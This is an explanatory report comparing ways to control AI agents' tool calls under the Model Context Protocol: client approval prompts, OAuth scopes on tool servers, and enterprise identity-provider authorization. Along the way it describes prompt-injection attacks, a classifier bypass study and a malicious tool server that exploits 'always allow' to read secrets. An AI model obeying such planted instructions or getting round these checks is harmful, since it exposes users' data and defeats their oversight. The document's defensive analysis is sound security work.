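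Suppose an employer sets the connector tool `delete_issue` to "ask". In the terminal, Claude Code prompts the user before every deletion, even if the user has turned prompts off for everything else. In a local session in the desktop app, a permission rule that the user wrote earlier may allow the same deletion without a prompt. An employer that needs the same result everywhere has to block the tool, which also takes it away from people who use it properly.

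An employer cannot always send different rules to different teams. Settings that Anthropic delivers through its own servers apply to everyone in the organisation. An employer can instead install different settings files on different groups of computers, but if a computer receives policies by more than one route, Claude Code by default uses the policies from only one.

### The least careful application

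An approval step in one application does not cover calls that another application sends. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents, of whom 91.1% used at least two agents and 73.8% used at least three.

If someone picked four applications at random from Majeed and colleagues' set, the chance that all four had an approval step would be 0.372⁴, or about 2%. One in five applications had neither an approval step nor an on/off list, so the chance that at least one of the four lacked both would be 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59%. People don't pick at random, and popular applications probably have better controls, so most users are likely to be better protected than these rough figures suggest.

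The least careful application matters more for some dangers than for others. An attacker who plants instructions in a bug report can wait for any application to read it, so one weak application may be enough. A model's ordinary mistakes, however, happen in whichever application the person is using, so someone who does most of their work in a strict application still gets most of the benefit of its prompts.

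Applications can also pass work to one another. Claude Code can run as a tool server and offer its own tools, such as editing files, to another client application. Anthropic then leaves it to that application to ask the user before each call.

Managed settings have the same limit, because each application reads its own. Claude Code and the Claude desktop app both have a setting named `managedMcpServers`, but they require different formats, so an administrator can't copy the list from one to the other. Cline uses different setting names. An employer that approves four applications may have to write one policy in four ways and check each version after updates.

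### How often people approve without reading

An approval prompt protects users only if they read and understand it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls it approval fatigue when people see so many prompts that they stop paying close attention.

In Claude Code, users approve 97% of permission prompts. This is weak evidence that they approve carelessly, because most of the calls are probably harmless and careful users would approve them too. Users reject 39% of plans, which suggests that they consider plans more closely than permission prompts. But they may also reject a safe plan because they want the work done differently.

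Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is more direct. The testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment. They knew that someone was evaluating them but not what the study measured. In each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

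None of the testers' own files were at risk, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. But the low stakes do not easily explain the fall from 17% to 5%, because they were just as low at the start of a session. Anthropic also used the result to justify a change to its own product.

Independent surveys show a similar pattern. Wu and colleagues asked developers about seven types of action, and 64% often approved at least one type without close review. The type most often approved this way, by 36% of developers, was access to the internet, outside services and connected tools, which covers most MCP calls. Even among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved some actions without close review.

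Knowing about the danger did not make people more careful either. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users could hear about more problems and see more prompts.

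Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked 107 software practitioners similar questions and let them choose more than one answer. Of these, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. People tend to overstate how careful they are, so the true shares who skim or approve by default may be higher.

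Stack Overflow's April 2026 survey seems to show more caution. In it, 60% of respondents blocked agents from making system changes without approval, and 63% rarely or never let agents run entirely on their own. These answers are compatible with the others, since a person can insist on approval prompts and still click through them without reading.

Reading an approval prompt may not be enough to judge an action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 incident reports involving agents and users' files. In 80, the user had let the agent act without prompts, and in 31, the prompt gave too little information for a sound decision. For example, the command `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains. Because the reports cover only incidents, they don't show how often approval fails.

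Using several client applications probably makes the fatigue worse. An application normally has no record of approvals the user gave elsewhere, so it requests approval again for the same tools.

### Fewer prompts, better chosen

Defenders of client control can accept this evidence and reply that applications should ask for permission less often. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 76.6% of respondents said they looked more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% at requests they didn't expect. An application that asked only about those requests would prompt people only when they say they look more carefully.

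Someone has to decide which tool calls should trigger a permission prompt, and users do not seem to do this well. By June 2026, nearly half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allowed any Python or Node program to run, which in practice allows almost anything.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. The experiment compared three controls: rules that people wrote in advance, approval of each action, and automated review. According to Salerno and colleagues, the users' own rules blocked the least overreach, meaning actions beyond what the user wanted. People set most of their rules to "ask", so they still had to answer prompts, and they explicitly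 approved most of the overreaching actions they saw.

An automated check may do better. In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. Human testers refused only six that the classifier let through, so using both would have stopped 943 commands, less than one percentage point more than the classifier alone. The comparison doesn't show how often the classifier blocks harmless calls.

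Data from real use is harder to interpret. Anthropic studied sessions that its safety system had flagged for review, and used a model to grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

The company Trajectory Labs tested both Claude Code and OpenAI's coding agent Codex for Anthropic, running each of 72 scenarios in which outside content contained hidden instructions ten times. With auto mode on, no attack succeeded against any of the three Claude models tested. This is weak evidence about auto mode, because on average only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the models without any checks. The Codex results are more informative. Attacks on its model succeeded 19.03% of the time with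 full access and 5.83% with Codex's own automated review, a reduction of about 70%. OpenAI has since released a newer version of that review.

Automated checks therefore seem to help, but they miss some attacks. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, wrote attacks to get past Anthropic's classifier. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. For major changes to live systems, Anthropic still advises users to review the agent's actions themselves.

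Managed settings let an employer make these choices for everyone who uses an application. In an example from Anthropic's documentation, a short file prevents users from turning off all prompts and makes Claude Code ignore their own permission rules. An employer can also turn auto mode off or make it the default.

Written instructions are a poor substitute for controls that the client application enforces. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (Soldani, 2026) distinguishes instructions, which only advise the agent, from permission rules and isolated environments, which software enforces. The user can remove any of these controls except a managed policy. If an employer writes "never delete bug reports" in a project's instruction file, the agent may still delete one, but a managed rule can make Claude Code block the deletion.

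Even that rule works only in Claude Code, and does nothing about deletions that the employee's other applications request.

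## The case for control by the tool server

A tool server can refuse a deletion no matter which application requests it. The employee who switched off `delete_issue` in the code editor still had seven other installations to change. The operator of the bug tracker could switch the tool off once on the server, and the change would also cover any application the employee installs later. For the employer with 500 such employees, one change on the server replaces up to 4,000 changes to individual installations.

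Control by the tool server doesn't depend on users reading prompts or on client applications behaving well. Hidden instructions in a web page may lead a model to request a deletion, but they can't add a permission to the access token that the application sends with the call.

Agents can get around a tool server's rule by using the command line. A limit on the credential applies to both routes, as long as the agent has no stronger credential elsewhere, because the service behind the tool server also checks the credential. The case for server control therefore depends largely on how applications get their access tokens and what those tokens permit.

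### From a refused request to an access token

MCP makes authorization optional. Suppose a code editor connects for the first time to a remote bug tracker that requires a token. The editor sends a request without one, and the server refuses it:

```
HTTP/1.1 401 Unauthorized
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer
  resource_metadata="https://bugs.example.com/.well-known/oauth-protected-resource",
  scope="issues:read"
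```

The refusal gives the address of a metadata document and the scope that the request needs. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out what happens next:

1. The editor fetches the document, which names the authorization server for this tool server.
2. The editor fetches the authorization server's own metadata, which includes its issuer, a web address that serves as its unique name. The editor records the issuer.
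3. The editor registers with the authorization server, unless it already has an identifier that the authorization server accepts.
4. The editor generates a random secret and opens the authorization server's page in a browser. The link contains a fingerprint of the secret, the scopes requested and the address of the tool server.
5. The user signs in and consents. The authorization server sends the browser back to the editor with a short-lived code.
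6. The editor sends the code, the secret and the tool server's address to the authorization server. If the secret matches the fingerprint, the authorization server issues an access token.
7. The editor repeats its first request with the token attached. The tool server checks that the token is valid and meant for this server, then answers.

The secret and its fingerprint are part of a method called PKCE. Someone who intercepts the code in step 5 can't exchange it for a token without the secret, which has not yet left the editor.

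The check in step 7 protects the user from other tool servers. Suppose the user has also connected the editor to a stranger's weather server. The stranger receives a token with every request and could try it on the bug tracker, but the bug tracker must reject any token that the authorization server did not issue for the bug tracker. If all servers skipped this check, an untrustworthy server could act as the user on all the others.

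### Requests for further scopes

The bug tracker in the example required only `issues:read`. Under the specification, client applications should request only the scopes they need, starting with any that the server names in its refusal. If the refusal names none, the application should, under Model Context Protocol, request every scope in the server's metadata. The maintainers intend that list to be minimal, but if a developer lists every scope the server has, many applications will request them all when they first connect.

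When the user later asks the editor to file a bug report, the token doesn't allow it, so the server returns a 403 error that names `issues:write`, and the editor opens the consent page again. A user who only reads reports never grants permission to write them. The server can also choose the required scope based on a call's arguments, for example by requiring an extra scope to write to a public project.

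Client applications have to handle these requests correctly, and some have not. WunderGraph's *MCP Scope Step-Up Authorization* describes an agent that had permission to read employee records and then tried to update one. The client's SDK requested the write scope in place of the read scope. The new token allowed writing but not reading, so the next read opened another consent page and the scope was replaced again. The browser kept opening in an endless loop. Under the July 2026 specification, applications should add new scopes to the earlier ones and limit retries.

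Narrow scopes also mean more consent pages. Each installation obtains its own token, so the employee with eight installations might have to approve the same extra scope eight times. People who approve prompts without reading them may well do the same with consent pages.

### One scope for reading and deleting

A server can enforce only the distinctions its scopes make. In version 1.4.0 of GitHub's tool server, released in June (GitHub, 2026), the tools that read files, delete files, search for users and list starred repositories all require the same scope, `repo`. According to GitHub's *Scopes for OAuth apps*, `repo` gives full access to public and private repositories, including permission to change code, and covers some of an organisation's projects, team memberships and invitations. Deleting a whole repository requires a separate scope, but an agent with `repo` can delete the files in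 it one at a time.

Since January, according to GitHub (2026), applications that connect to its remote server through OAuth have received requests for further scopes when they need them. This change does not separate reading from deleting, because an agent must obtain `repo` to read a private file, and a later call to delete the file then prompts no new request. GitHub (2026) also announced support for the July 2026 revision of MCP a few days before the revision was released, but the protocol leaves each service to define its own scopes.

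GitHub offers narrower access in other ways. A GitHub App, one of the two ways to register an application with GitHub, has separate permissions for different kinds of action. In October, GitHub (2026) added more of these permissions so that developers could request fewer sensitive ones. An organisation can also install a GitHub App on selected repositories only. MintMCP, a company that hosts connections to tool servers, notes in its setup guide that this choice limits every tool call. A user can instead create a fine-grained personal access token, a long-lived key with detailed permissions. GitHub's tool server still shows the key's holder all its tools, but GitHub refuses calls that the key does not permit.

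The tool server also has a read-only mode, which removes every tool that changes anything. The person who sets up the connection chooses this mode, using a start-up option for a local copy or a different web address for the remote one, so it is not control by the server. The employee would have to set it in every installation, and the token would still permit deletion if another program obtained it. For its desktop app, Anthropic advises employers to combine the `repo` scope with read-only mode or rules for individual tools, because the scope alone does not keep a session read-only.

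Firerun's *Supabase Scoped Access Tokens Reach GA, and MCP Now Honors Them* (2026) reports that until October, anyone who connected an agent to the tool server run by Supabase, a database company, had to give it a token with full access. Users can now create a token for selected projects, with read or read-write permission for each kind of resource, and the server checks those permissions on every tool call. Database queries run read-only unless the token allows writing. But users must choose the narrower token themselves, since signing in through a browser on Supabase's command-line program still creates one that covers the whole account.

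### Checks on the authorization server

In most uses of OAuth, a developer decides which services an application will connect to. In MCP, the user can add any tool server, and that tool server specifies its own authorization server. A client application may therefore interact with an authorization server that an attacker runs.

Suppose a user adds an attacker's tool server to the code editor. The editor opens the attacker's sign-in page, which redirects the browser to the bug tracker's real authorization server with a request in the editor's name. The user sees a familiar consent page and agrees. The real authorization server returns a code to the editor, but the editor has recorded the attacker's authorization server for this sign-in, so it sends the code and its secret there. The attacker can then exchange them for a token that gives access to the user's bug reports.

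The issuer check stops this. The real authorization server includes its issuer with the code, and the editor discards the code because that issuer differs from the one it recorded in step 2. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the July 2026 version requires applications to make this comparison whenever the response includes an issuer. Authorization servers "should" include one but don't have to. If an authorization server leaves it out and has never advertised support for the check, the application proceeds without checking. The maintainers expect a later version to make the issuer compulsory.

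The same revision restricts where applications may use their own credentials. When an application registers with an authorization server, it receives an identifier and sometimes a secret. If the tool server's metadata later names a different authorization server, the operator may have moved to a new provider, or an attacker may have altered the metadata. The Model Context Protocol now forbids the application to reuse its stored credentials with the new authorization server, so the application must register again.

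### Three ways to register a client application

Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* describes three ways for an authorization server to learn an application's name and return address.

A developer or administrator can register an application with the authorization server before anyone uses it. This suits companies that already work together, but no developer can register with every authorization server that a user might encounter.

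With dynamic registration, the application registers itself by sending its details to an open address. It receives a new identifier, usually without anyone checking those details.

With a metadata document, the developer publishes a small file on the web and the application gives the file's address as its identifier:

```
{
  "client_id": "https://editor.example.com/oauth/client.json",
  "client_name": "Example Editor",
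  "redirect_uris": ["http://127.0.0.1:3000/callback"]
}
```

The authorization server fetches the file, checks that the identifier matches the address the file came from, and accepts only the return addresses the file lists. The November 2025 version of the specification already recommended this method (Model Context Protocol (2025)). The July 2026 version deprecated dynamic registration, keeping it for authorization servers that don't support metadata documents.

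Dynamic registration creates far more records than metadata documents do. In a blog post on the change, the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol explain that a dynamic registration belongs to one installation, so the Claude desktop app on a Windows computer and the same app on a Mac create two. For 500 people with four applications on two computers each, one authorization server may hold 500 × 4 × 2 = 4,000 records. With metadata documents, four addresses identify the four applications at every authorization server that supports these documents.

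| | In advance | Dynamic | Metadata document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets it up | Developer or administrator, at each authorization server | Each installation, automatically | Developer, once |
| Identifiers in the example | 4 | Up to 4,000 | 4 |
| To block one application | Suspend one identifier | Find up to 1,000 records and stop new ones | Refuse one address |
| Main drawback | Impractical for unfamiliar servers | Anyone can create records | Developer must host a file |

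Suppose an administrator wants to block one of the four applications because it has a security flaw. Under dynamic registration, the application has up to 1,000 records, each with a name supplied by the installation. Even if the administrator finds and removes them all, a blocked installation can register again and receive a new identifier. With metadata documents, the administrator can block the application with one rule that refuses its address. The administrator can also allow only the four approved addresses, so a fifth application fails the first time someone tries to connect it.

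The audit log also becomes easier to use. To find out which application deleted a set of records, an investigator can group the log by four addresses instead of working out which of 4,000 identifiers belong together. However, the address does not show which computer made the call, whereas dynamic registration would have given each computer its own identifier. If an employee loses a laptop, blocking the address would cut off that application for all 500 people, so the administrator has to revoke the tokens issued to the laptop instead.

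GitHub shows what an operator can do when each application has its own identifier. It requires developers to register an application before it can reach GitHub's remote tool server through OAuth. An organisation can stop its members from requesting new applications (GitHub, 2026). Its owners can also see how much each installed app has used Copilot, GitHub's AI service, and suspend any of those apps (GitHub, 2026).

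None of this works when someone pastes a personal access token into an application, which GitHub's tool server also allows, because the token identifies the person and the application needs no registration. OAuth identifiers can also be unreliable, because a program on the user's computer may be able to impersonate another application.

### How well remote servers check their callers

Three studies from 2026 show how far real servers fall short of these rules. They cover different groups of servers, and their headline numbers are easy to misread.

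In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 28,715 possible addresses from FOFA and Shodan, two search engines that index internet-connected machines. They sent each address an MCP handshake and found 7,973 live servers. In a manual check of 100, only one was not an MCP server. Of the live servers, 40.55% let anyone use their tools without a credential, 30.45% used OAuth, and 29% used a fixed token or key.

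Most of the open servers the researchers sampled were tests or demonstrations with no sensitive data. One exposed a company's internal customer database. Its operators had left out authentication by mistake, so anyone who found the server could query more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and home or business addresses. No setting in the company's own client applications could have prevented this, because an outsider could use any client.

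The researchers then tested 119 of the servers that used OAuth and found at least one flaw in each, 325 in all. They chose the 119 from 1,118 servers that offered dynamic registration, because they could test those without registering by hand, and excluded 316 with strict company access controls. The 119 therefore don't represent remote servers in general.

The most common flaw, in 114 servers, was accepting any return address from an anonymous caller. An attacker can register an application with their own return address and send a victim the link to the consent page. If the victim consents, the authorization code goes to the attacker. Open dynamic registration comes close to permitting this by design, so a sample of servers that offer it was likely to contain many with this flaw. But 81 servers also failed to enforce PKCE, and 72 didn't show the return address on the consent page. Both are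 ordinary failures to carry out a check. Zhou and colleagues stopped before taking over any real accounts, so their results show only what an attacker could do.

Repairing an authorization server once protects the users of every client application that connects through it, but a carelessly run server exposes all of those users, even the ones who chose their applications carefully.

Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, searched eleven sources, including package registries, MCP directories and records of web certificates. In four scans during July, he confirmed 640 live servers and tested 414 of them by sending requests. He reports that 91.8% of the tested servers lacked OAuth. A server without OAuth may still require a key, so this figure does not show how many were open to anyone. Padilla also excluded servers that answered his first request with an authentication error, which removed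 many of the servers most likely to use OAuth. His third scan is a better guide to open access. It found that 106 of 464 confirmed servers, or 23%, exposed tools without any credential.

More worryingly, Padilla also counted 687 tools across the 640 servers that appeared to run operating system commands for anyone who called them. Tests of the 414 servers led to 68 vulnerability reports. In one case, a document search server put the caller's text directly into a database query, so a caller could change what the query did. Requiring an access token with narrow scopes would not have fixed that mistake, but fewer people could have exploited it.

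Many of these servers were probably short-lived experiments, since 41.6% of those in the third scan were gone three days later. Both studies also miss servers reachable only from inside a company's network. If Lowin is right that perhaps ten public servers get heavy use, an average over thousands of servers is a poor guide to the ones that handle most tool calls. The average matters more to an employee who connects an unfamiliar server found in a directory, because that server may have no access controls.

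*State of MCP Server Security 2025*, a report for the security company Astrix (Skverer, 2025), examined the code of more than 5,200 open-source servers and found that 88% required credentials, while 53% relied on long-lived keys. The 88% does not contradict the number of open servers in the other studies, because a server may need a key for the service behind it and still accept calls from anyone. The 53% suggests that many developers have not adopted the short-lived, narrow tokens that the case for server control depends on.

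OX Security, which sells security software, analyzed 15,465 servers from three public registries, as Muncaster (2026) reports in *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn*. The servers used 5,095 different hostnames, the part of a web address that identifies a machine, and nearly 16% of these led to machines outside the United States. The location is not a flaw in itself, but it matters to a company that must keep its data in one country, and MCP has no way to express such a rule.

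Over 100 of the hostnames, more than 2%, no longer led to a working server, and some were for sale. Whoever buys one can run a server at the old address and receive calls from any application that still lists it. Control by the server doesn't protect the user when the server itself is the danger. OX Security demonstrated a similar problem with a malicious server connected to Claude Code, which was running an older, smaller model. The server first requested a harmless file, and the user chose "always allow". It then requested a file of secrets and received it without another prompt. Anthropic replied that this was the documented behaviour of "always allow".

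### Policies and data that cross servers

Even a well-run tool server controls only its own tools. An employee who wants to stop every agent from deleting anything has to set that rule separately on six servers, using whatever settings each operator offers. The bug tracker may have a separate scope for deletion, while GitHub's `repo` scope covers both reading and deleting files. The employee also can't set a rule that an operator doesn't support.

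This part of the objection is not decisive, because the specification allows several tool servers to share a separate authorization server. An employer that runs its own tool servers could use a single authorization server to decide which employees and applications receive which scopes. The tool servers would still have to define scopes that match the employer's policy, and the employer could not do this for a tool server that requires its own authorization server.

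Data that moves between servers is a harder problem. Suppose an agent reads a customer's record from a sales database and copies it into a public bug report. The employee has permission to do both, and both requests are valid, but only the client application handles both. The sales server gets no information about where the text goes next, and the bug tracker gets none about where it came from.

The rule that each token works on only one server makes this separation stricter. It prevents the sales server from using the employee's token on the bug tracker, but it also leaves the two servers without a shared token that would link the calls. If both servers keep logs under the employee's work account, an investigator could match the logs afterwards, but the record would already be public by then.

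A server can do more when it receives both the read and the write. In the attack the NSA describes, an agent copied text from a private GitHub repository into a public one, and both calls went to GitHub's server. The server's operator could record that a token has just read private material and temporarily block it from writing anywhere public. The protocol has had no sessions since July 2026, so the operator would have to keep that record itself. A simpler defence is to limit each token to one repository, which stops the copy without any record of earlier calls.

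GitHub's lockdown mode reduces the same risk earlier. In public repositories, it withholds issues and comments written by people without permission to change the code, so a stranger's hidden instructions are less likely to reach the model. It can't filter what the agent reads through other servers. An instruction on a web page can still lead the agent to call GitHub with a valid token, and GitHub's server has no record of the page.

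## The case for control by the organisation's identity provider

An employer can set rules on tool servers that it runs itself, but many of the services its staff use belong to other companies, each with its own authorization server. Employees often sign in to those services through a shared identity provider, such as Okta or Microsoft Entra ID, which gives each employee one account for all their work applications. The employer uses the identity provider to control who may use which application. When someone resigns, an administrator can disable that one account instead of a separate account for each application.

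The argument for control by the identity provider is that an employer should make its decisions about AI applications in one place. The employer with 500 staff has up to 24,000 connections across four client applications and six tool servers. If everyone has the same permissions, it needs at most 24 rules, one for each combination of client application and tool server. Withdrawing one tool server means changing four rules.

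Employees also gain, because they no longer face a consent page for every server. Anthropic's *Centrally manage authorization for MCP connectors* quotes an engineer at the finance company Ramp, where 2,000 employees now find their tool servers connected when they first log in. In the same product announcement, Supabase's head of security says that people who wanted to use its database service through Claude previously had to own the company's account or receive a personal access token. These are endorsements from customers and partners, but they describe the same repeated consent and pasted keys that cause trouble elsewhere.

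### Why ordinary consent leaves unmanaged connections

Suppose Ana connects her code editor to the bug tracker in the ordinary way. The editor opens a browser at the tracker's authorization server, which sends her to her employer's identity provider to sign in. The identity provider confirms who she is and sends the browser back to that server. The identity provider's log shows that Ana signed in to the bug tracker, exactly as it would if she had opened the tracker to read a report.

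The tracker then shows its consent page. Ana agrees, and the editor receives an access token. The identity provider takes no part in these steps, so it has no record that the editor can now act in the tracker on Ana's behalf. *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026), a draft internet standard, describes this link between two applications, invisible to the identity provider, as the problem it is meant to solve.

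The employer can't block such an unmanaged connection at the identity provider without also blocking Ana from the tracker. The connection may also outlast her job. Disabling her account at the identity provider prevents her from signing in again, but a refresh token the editor already has keeps working until it expires, someone cancels the grant, or someone closes her tracker account.

### How Enterprise-Managed Authorization works

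Enterprise-Managed Authorization is an optional extension to MCP that makes the client application ask the identity provider before it connects. The employer first has to set up three relationships. The identity provider must recognise the application, the tool server's authorization server must recognise the application too, and that authorization server must trust the employer's identity provider. Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* then describes this sequence, here with Ana's editor:

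1. Ana signs in to the editor through the identity provider. The editor receives an ID token, a signed statement of who she is.
2. The editor sends the ID token back to the identity provider and requests a second signed document, addressed to the bug tracker's authorization server. This is the identity assertion grant, which the specifications abbreviate to ID-JAG.
3. The identity provider checks that it issued the ID token to this editor. It then applies the administrator's policy, which can depend on Ana's role and groups, and approves all, some or none of the requested scopes.
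4. If it approves, the editor receives the identity assertion grant and sends it to the tracker's authorization server. That server checks it, applies its own rules and returns an access token, without showing Ana a consent page.
5. The editor attaches the access token to its tool calls.

Each document has a different audience, meaning the party that should accept it:

| Document | Issuer | Audience | Purpose |
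|---|---|---|---|
| ID token | Identity provider | Client application | Shows who signed in |
| Identity assertion grant | Identity provider | Tool server's authorization server | Obtains an access token without a consent page |
| Access token | Tool server's authorization server | Tool server | Authorises tool calls |

The identity assertion grant usually expires within minutes, unlike the lasting permissions, also called grants, that people leave behind on authorization servers. It also works at only one authorization server, so a thief who stole Ana's grant for the bug tracker couldn't use it to reach the sales database.

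Parecki and colleagues have the tool server's own authorization server issue the access token, rather than the identity provider. That server can reduce the scopes further or refuse the request, so a company that sells a service doesn't have to let its customers' identity providers issue its tokens.

### An allowed request and a refused one

Ana is an engineer, and her employer's policy lets engineers' code editors read bug reports but not write them. Her editor asks for both `issues:read` and `issues:write`. The identity provider approves only the first, and the identity assertion grant contains:

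```
{
  "iss": "https://login.employer.example",
  "aud": "https://auth.bugs.example.com",
  "sub": "ana-4821",
  "client_id": "https://editor.example.com/oauth/client.json",
  "resource": "https://bugs.example.com/mcp",
  "scope": "issues:read",
  "jti": "9f31c07a",
  "iat": 1796472000,
  "exp": 1796472300
}
```

The first two lines name the issuer and the audience. The next two identify Ana and the editor, and the last two give the times of issue and expiry, 300 seconds apart. The tracker's authorization server checks the signature and confirms that it is the intended audience. It also checks that the editor presenting the document is the one named in it. The server then issues an access token for `issues:read`. The editor can list bug reports, but the tracker refuses a call to `create_issue`. If the editor asks the identity provider for the missing scope, the identity provider applies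 the same policy again.

Ben works in sales, and the policy gives sales staff no access to the tracker through AI applications. When he asks his chat app about a bug, the app requests an identity assertion grant for the same authorization server. The identity provider returns an error instead of a grant, so the app has nothing to exchange for an access token. Ana would get the same refusal if she used a fifth application that her employer had not approved, because the policy depends on the application as well as the person.

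The authorization server also has to refuse documents from the wrong identity provider. An attacker could run an identity provider and sign a document that names Ana, and the signature would be valid. Anthropic's *Enterprise Managed Auth for connectors* therefore tells server developers to keep a separate list of trusted issuers for each customer and to reject documents from any other issuer.

Refusing Ben access works only if he can't use the ordinary consent page instead. Under the extension's documentation, client applications should not open that page when a server requires the managed route, and Anthropic lets administrators make the managed route compulsory for a connector. But that setting applies only to Anthropic's applications, so another application could still send Ben to the consent page. To close this gap for every application, the tracker's operator has to turn off ordinary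 consent for all of that employer's staff.

### From Cross App Access to an MCP extension

The method is older than its use in MCP. Parecki and McGuinness published a first draft of *Identity Assertion Authorization Grant* (2024) in July 2024, when Parecki already worked for Okta. Okta launched the method as Cross App Access in June 2025. It presented the product as a way to address connections between applications that security teams could track only by hand, according to Security Boulevard's *Okta Introduces Cross App Access to Secure AI Agents in Enterprise* (2025).

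In the same month, *Enable enterprise IdP policy controls during MCP OAuth flows* (Parecki, 2025) proposed adding the method to MCP. The protocol's maintainers declared the resulting extension stable on 18 June 2026. Okta (2026) confirms that Cross App Access and Enterprise-Managed Authorization are two names for the same thing.

Okta has a commercial interest in a design that puts identity providers in charge, but the method is no longer Okta's alone. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards, has taken over the draft, and one of its three authors works for Okta's competitor Ping Identity. The document was still a draft in May 2026, so the stable MCP extension depends on a specification that could change.

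### Who supports it

The table combines the launch announcement by the Model Context Protocol maintainers with later additions, most of them from *Enterprise-managed auth is GA* (2026), a post by WorkOS, which sells sign-in software to developers.

| Party | Support | Still limited or planned |
|---|---|---|
| Identity providers | Okta | Ping, Descope and Oracle, through a link to Okta |
| Client applications | Claude, Claude Code and Cowork, generally available since 24 August 2026 | Visual Studio Code, in preview since June |
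| Tool servers | Asana, Atlassian, Canva, Datadog, Figma, Granola, Linear, Notion, Slack and Supabase | Exa, Miro and Zoom |

Developers can also build support into their own programs. In June, Okta reported that MCP's official software kits for TypeScript and Java included the extension and that Python support was in progress. The Agentic AI Foundation has published a working configuration for agentgateway, a program that sits between client applications and tool servers.

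The ten servers in the table are about 1% of the more than 950 listed in Anthropic's directory in July. They include some widely used workplace services, so their share of tool calls is probably much larger. An employee who uses six tool servers, four of them in the table, would still have to connect the other two by ordinary consent in each of eight installations.

The shortage of identity providers may matter more. Microsoft is listed as an adopter because of its code editor, so the listing doesn't show that its identity provider works with the extension. Customers want to use Microsoft Entra ID with Atlassian's tool server, according to *Add Microsoft Entra ID Supportability for Enterprise Managed Authentication (XAA)*, a request in Atlassian's public tracker. Atlassian had neither tested nor documented the combination, and its instructions covered only Okta.

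In November, Okta began letting companies keep their staff and agents in another identity provider that supports Cross App Access, according to FinWave Japan's *Okta、「Okta for AI Agents」で他社IdPの標準対応を本日から提供* (2026). The agent presents a token from that provider, and Okta checks it and issues a short-lived token of its own, limited to what the agent needs. Okta's example is a company that buys another and wants the new staff's agents to work with its applications immediately. Okta still handles the exchange, so the company needs a contract with Okta. Descope's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* describes Descope's own support for both sides of the exchange, which suggests that direct alternatives are coming.

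### All three parties have to take part

The biggest practical obstacle is that the identity provider, client application and authorization server must all support the method. The maintainers acknowledge in the charter of the group they set up to coordinate adoption, published by Model Context Protocol, that it "only delivers value" when all three work together. If any one of them lacks support, the user has to use the consent page again.

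Some common set-ups don't qualify at all:

- A tool server that requires no credentials never asks for an access token, so the identity provider has nothing to approve.
- Dynamic registration doesn't work, because the identity provider writes a fixed client identifier into every document.
- Parecki and colleagues recommend the method only for applications that can keep a secret of their own. A program on an employee's laptop usually can't, since anyone who has the program can take it apart. The draft advises such programs to use ordinary consent.

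The last restriction affects code editors and terminal agents, which are among the client applications developers use most. It is only a recommendation, and both Visual Studio Code and Claude Code now support the extension. But when an installed program has no secret, the authorization server has weaker evidence of the program's identity.

### Connections rather than actions

The identity provider decides whether Ana's editor may obtain a token for the bug tracker. It doesn't receive the tool calls that follow. If the token lasts an hour and the editor makes 200 calls in that time, the identity provider has made one decision, before anyone could know what the calls would be.

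Scopes can make the policy a little more precise. If the tracker has a separate scope for deletion, the employer can withhold it from every AI application, but it can't withhold individual actions within a scope as broad as GitHub's `repo`. The identity provider also can't distinguish deleting one duplicate report from deleting a thousand. Ehsan Hosseini concludes that employers still need separate rules for sensitive actions (summarised in InfoQ, 2026).

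Okta's *Cross App Access extends MCP to bring enterprise-grade security* makes a stronger claim, that the method helps ensure "every agent action is logged and fully revocable". The exchange of documents doesn't support this. The identity provider can log each identity assertion grant it issues, but only the client application, the tool server or something between them can log the deletion of a report, and revoking a token doesn't restore the report. *Agent gateway lets Okta police AI agent runtime actions* (Anthony, 2026) reports that Okta has since added a gateway to judge agents' actions as they happen.

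Automatic connection can increase the harm from a poisoned tool or document. Under ordinary consent, an employee who never uses the sales database from the code editor probably never connects it there. Under the extension, the editor may be connected to every server that the administrator approved for the employee's group, so a hidden instruction could make the editor misuse more tools. An administrator can avoid this by approving servers separately for each application, but then has more rules to maintain.

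The consent page also let Ana choose an account, a workspace and sometimes a narrower set of permissions. Without it, the authorization server has to determine these from the identity assertion grant. WorkOS warns that a server that matches people to the wrong accounts can give an employee two separate identities. But removing the choice of account makes it harder for an employee to connect a personal account to a work tool by mistake.

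### Whether Ana or her agent acted

The document in the example identifies both Ana and her code editor, which is better than a shared key that identifies only Ana. But it doesn't show whether Ana asked for a change or a background agent in the editor made it while she slept, because the user and client identifier would be the same in both cases.

The draft has an optional field for the "actor", the party acting on the user's behalf, but it doesn't define how an identity provider should check an actor or when to fill in the field. Parecki and colleagues warn against using the client application's identity in place of the actor's. They leave the rules to later extensions, partly because a careless design could let an application pair Ana's valid sign-in with an unrelated agent and so exaggerate that agent's authority.

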